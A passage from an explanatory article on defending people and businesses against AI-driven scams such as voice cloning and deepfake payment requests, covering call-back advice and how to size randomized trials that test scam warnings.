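> If a message asks you to log in, pay, change bank details or give a code, don't use its links or phone numbers, even if the spelling is good. Open the app or website as you usually do, or ring a number you already had.

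The instruction works like a call-back check, because the person chooses which website to open, however convincing the message is. CommBank's *3 AI-driven scams to watch out for* quotes Sarv Girn giving the same advice, not to "go back to the same channel". The argument for this advice is strong, but there is little direct evidence of how many people would follow it, because the workplace trials mostly tested lessons about spotting suspicious emails.

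The agreement matters more for a business than for an individual. Half of the deepfake scam attempts that small businesses described to CommBank arrived by email, yet only 55% of the businesses had cross-checked a supplier's payment details in the previous six months. A firm can require staff to ring the supplier, on a number from the firm's own records, before paying a new account or changing an old one. The manager should announce the rule and say that it applies to the manager's own emails too, so that clerks don't have to decide whether an urgent message from the boss looks odd.

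The evidence for rehearsal is weak, since training in San Diego reduced clicks by only 1.7 percentage points. Reminders at the moment of risk have better support. Banners in the Swiss company cut dangerous actions by two-thirds, though only on emails the company knew to be fake. When someone makes a payment, the bank can check whether the supplier's name matches the account.

### Testing the warnings

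Anyone who runs such a campaign can find out whether it works by assigning the new warning to some people at random and the old one to the rest. A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each group:

n ≈ 16p(1 − p)/δ²

In this formula, p is the average of the two groups' rates of compliance or fraud, and δ is the difference between them. The 16 comes from the usual choice to accept a 5% risk of a false positive and aim for an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, which requires the true difference to be about 2.8 times its standard error. Setting δ equal to 2.8 × √(2p(1 − p)/n) and solving for n gives 2 × 2.8², or about 16, times p(1 − p)/δ².

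The table shows what this means for a warning that cuts compliance or fraud by a fifth. The simulated rates come from Heiding and colleagues, and the yearly fraud rate is hypothetical.

| Outcome | Old warning | New warning | People per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would or might comply with a simulated scam call | 16.5% | 13.2% | 1,900 |
| The same, for the cloned-sister call only | 36% | 28.8% | 680 |
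| Loses money to fraud within a year | 0.5% | 0.4% | 72,000 |
| The same, if only 30% of recipients read the warning | 0.5% | 0.47% | 860,000 |

A university could run either of the simulated trials for a modest sum. Only a large bank, a phone company or a government could run a trial on yearly losses, and it would need to make sure people read the message. A trial of television advertising would be harder still, because a campaign can only assign ads by area, and people in the same area tend to have similar rates of fraud. If each area has m participants and the correlation between them is ρ, the sample has to grow by a factor of 1 + (m − 1)ρ. With 1,000 people in each area and a correlation of just 0.001, the sample would grow from 72,000 to about 144,000.

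A cheaper approach is to test components in simulations first and take only the best version to a bank. One experiment can test two components at once. For example, researchers could divide 3,800 people into four groups of 950 to test whether a request works better than a mention of AI as the trigger, and whether a reminder helps. Each group would get a different combination, so each comparison would be between 1,900 people and 1,900 others. Finding out whether the reminder works better with one trigger than the other would take about four times as many people, if that difference were as large as the effects of the trigger and the reminder.

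The FTC's committee recommends showing people a message and then testing them with a staged scam, ideally after trying the wording on focus groups. For a voice-clone warning, the test could be a staged call to families who have agreed to receive one. Researchers should also have some relatives call from an unfamiliar number with a harmless request, to see whether the warning makes people refuse real relatives.

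The same method could provide the missing evidence on code words. Researchers can't make families remember a word, but they can randomly choose which families get help setting one up. Suppose that 36% of people without a word would comply with a caller using a relative's cloned voice, compared with 18% of people with one, and that the help raises the share of families with a word from 20% to 50%. Overall compliance would fall from 32.4% to 27%, and the trial would need about 1,150 families in each group to detect the difference.
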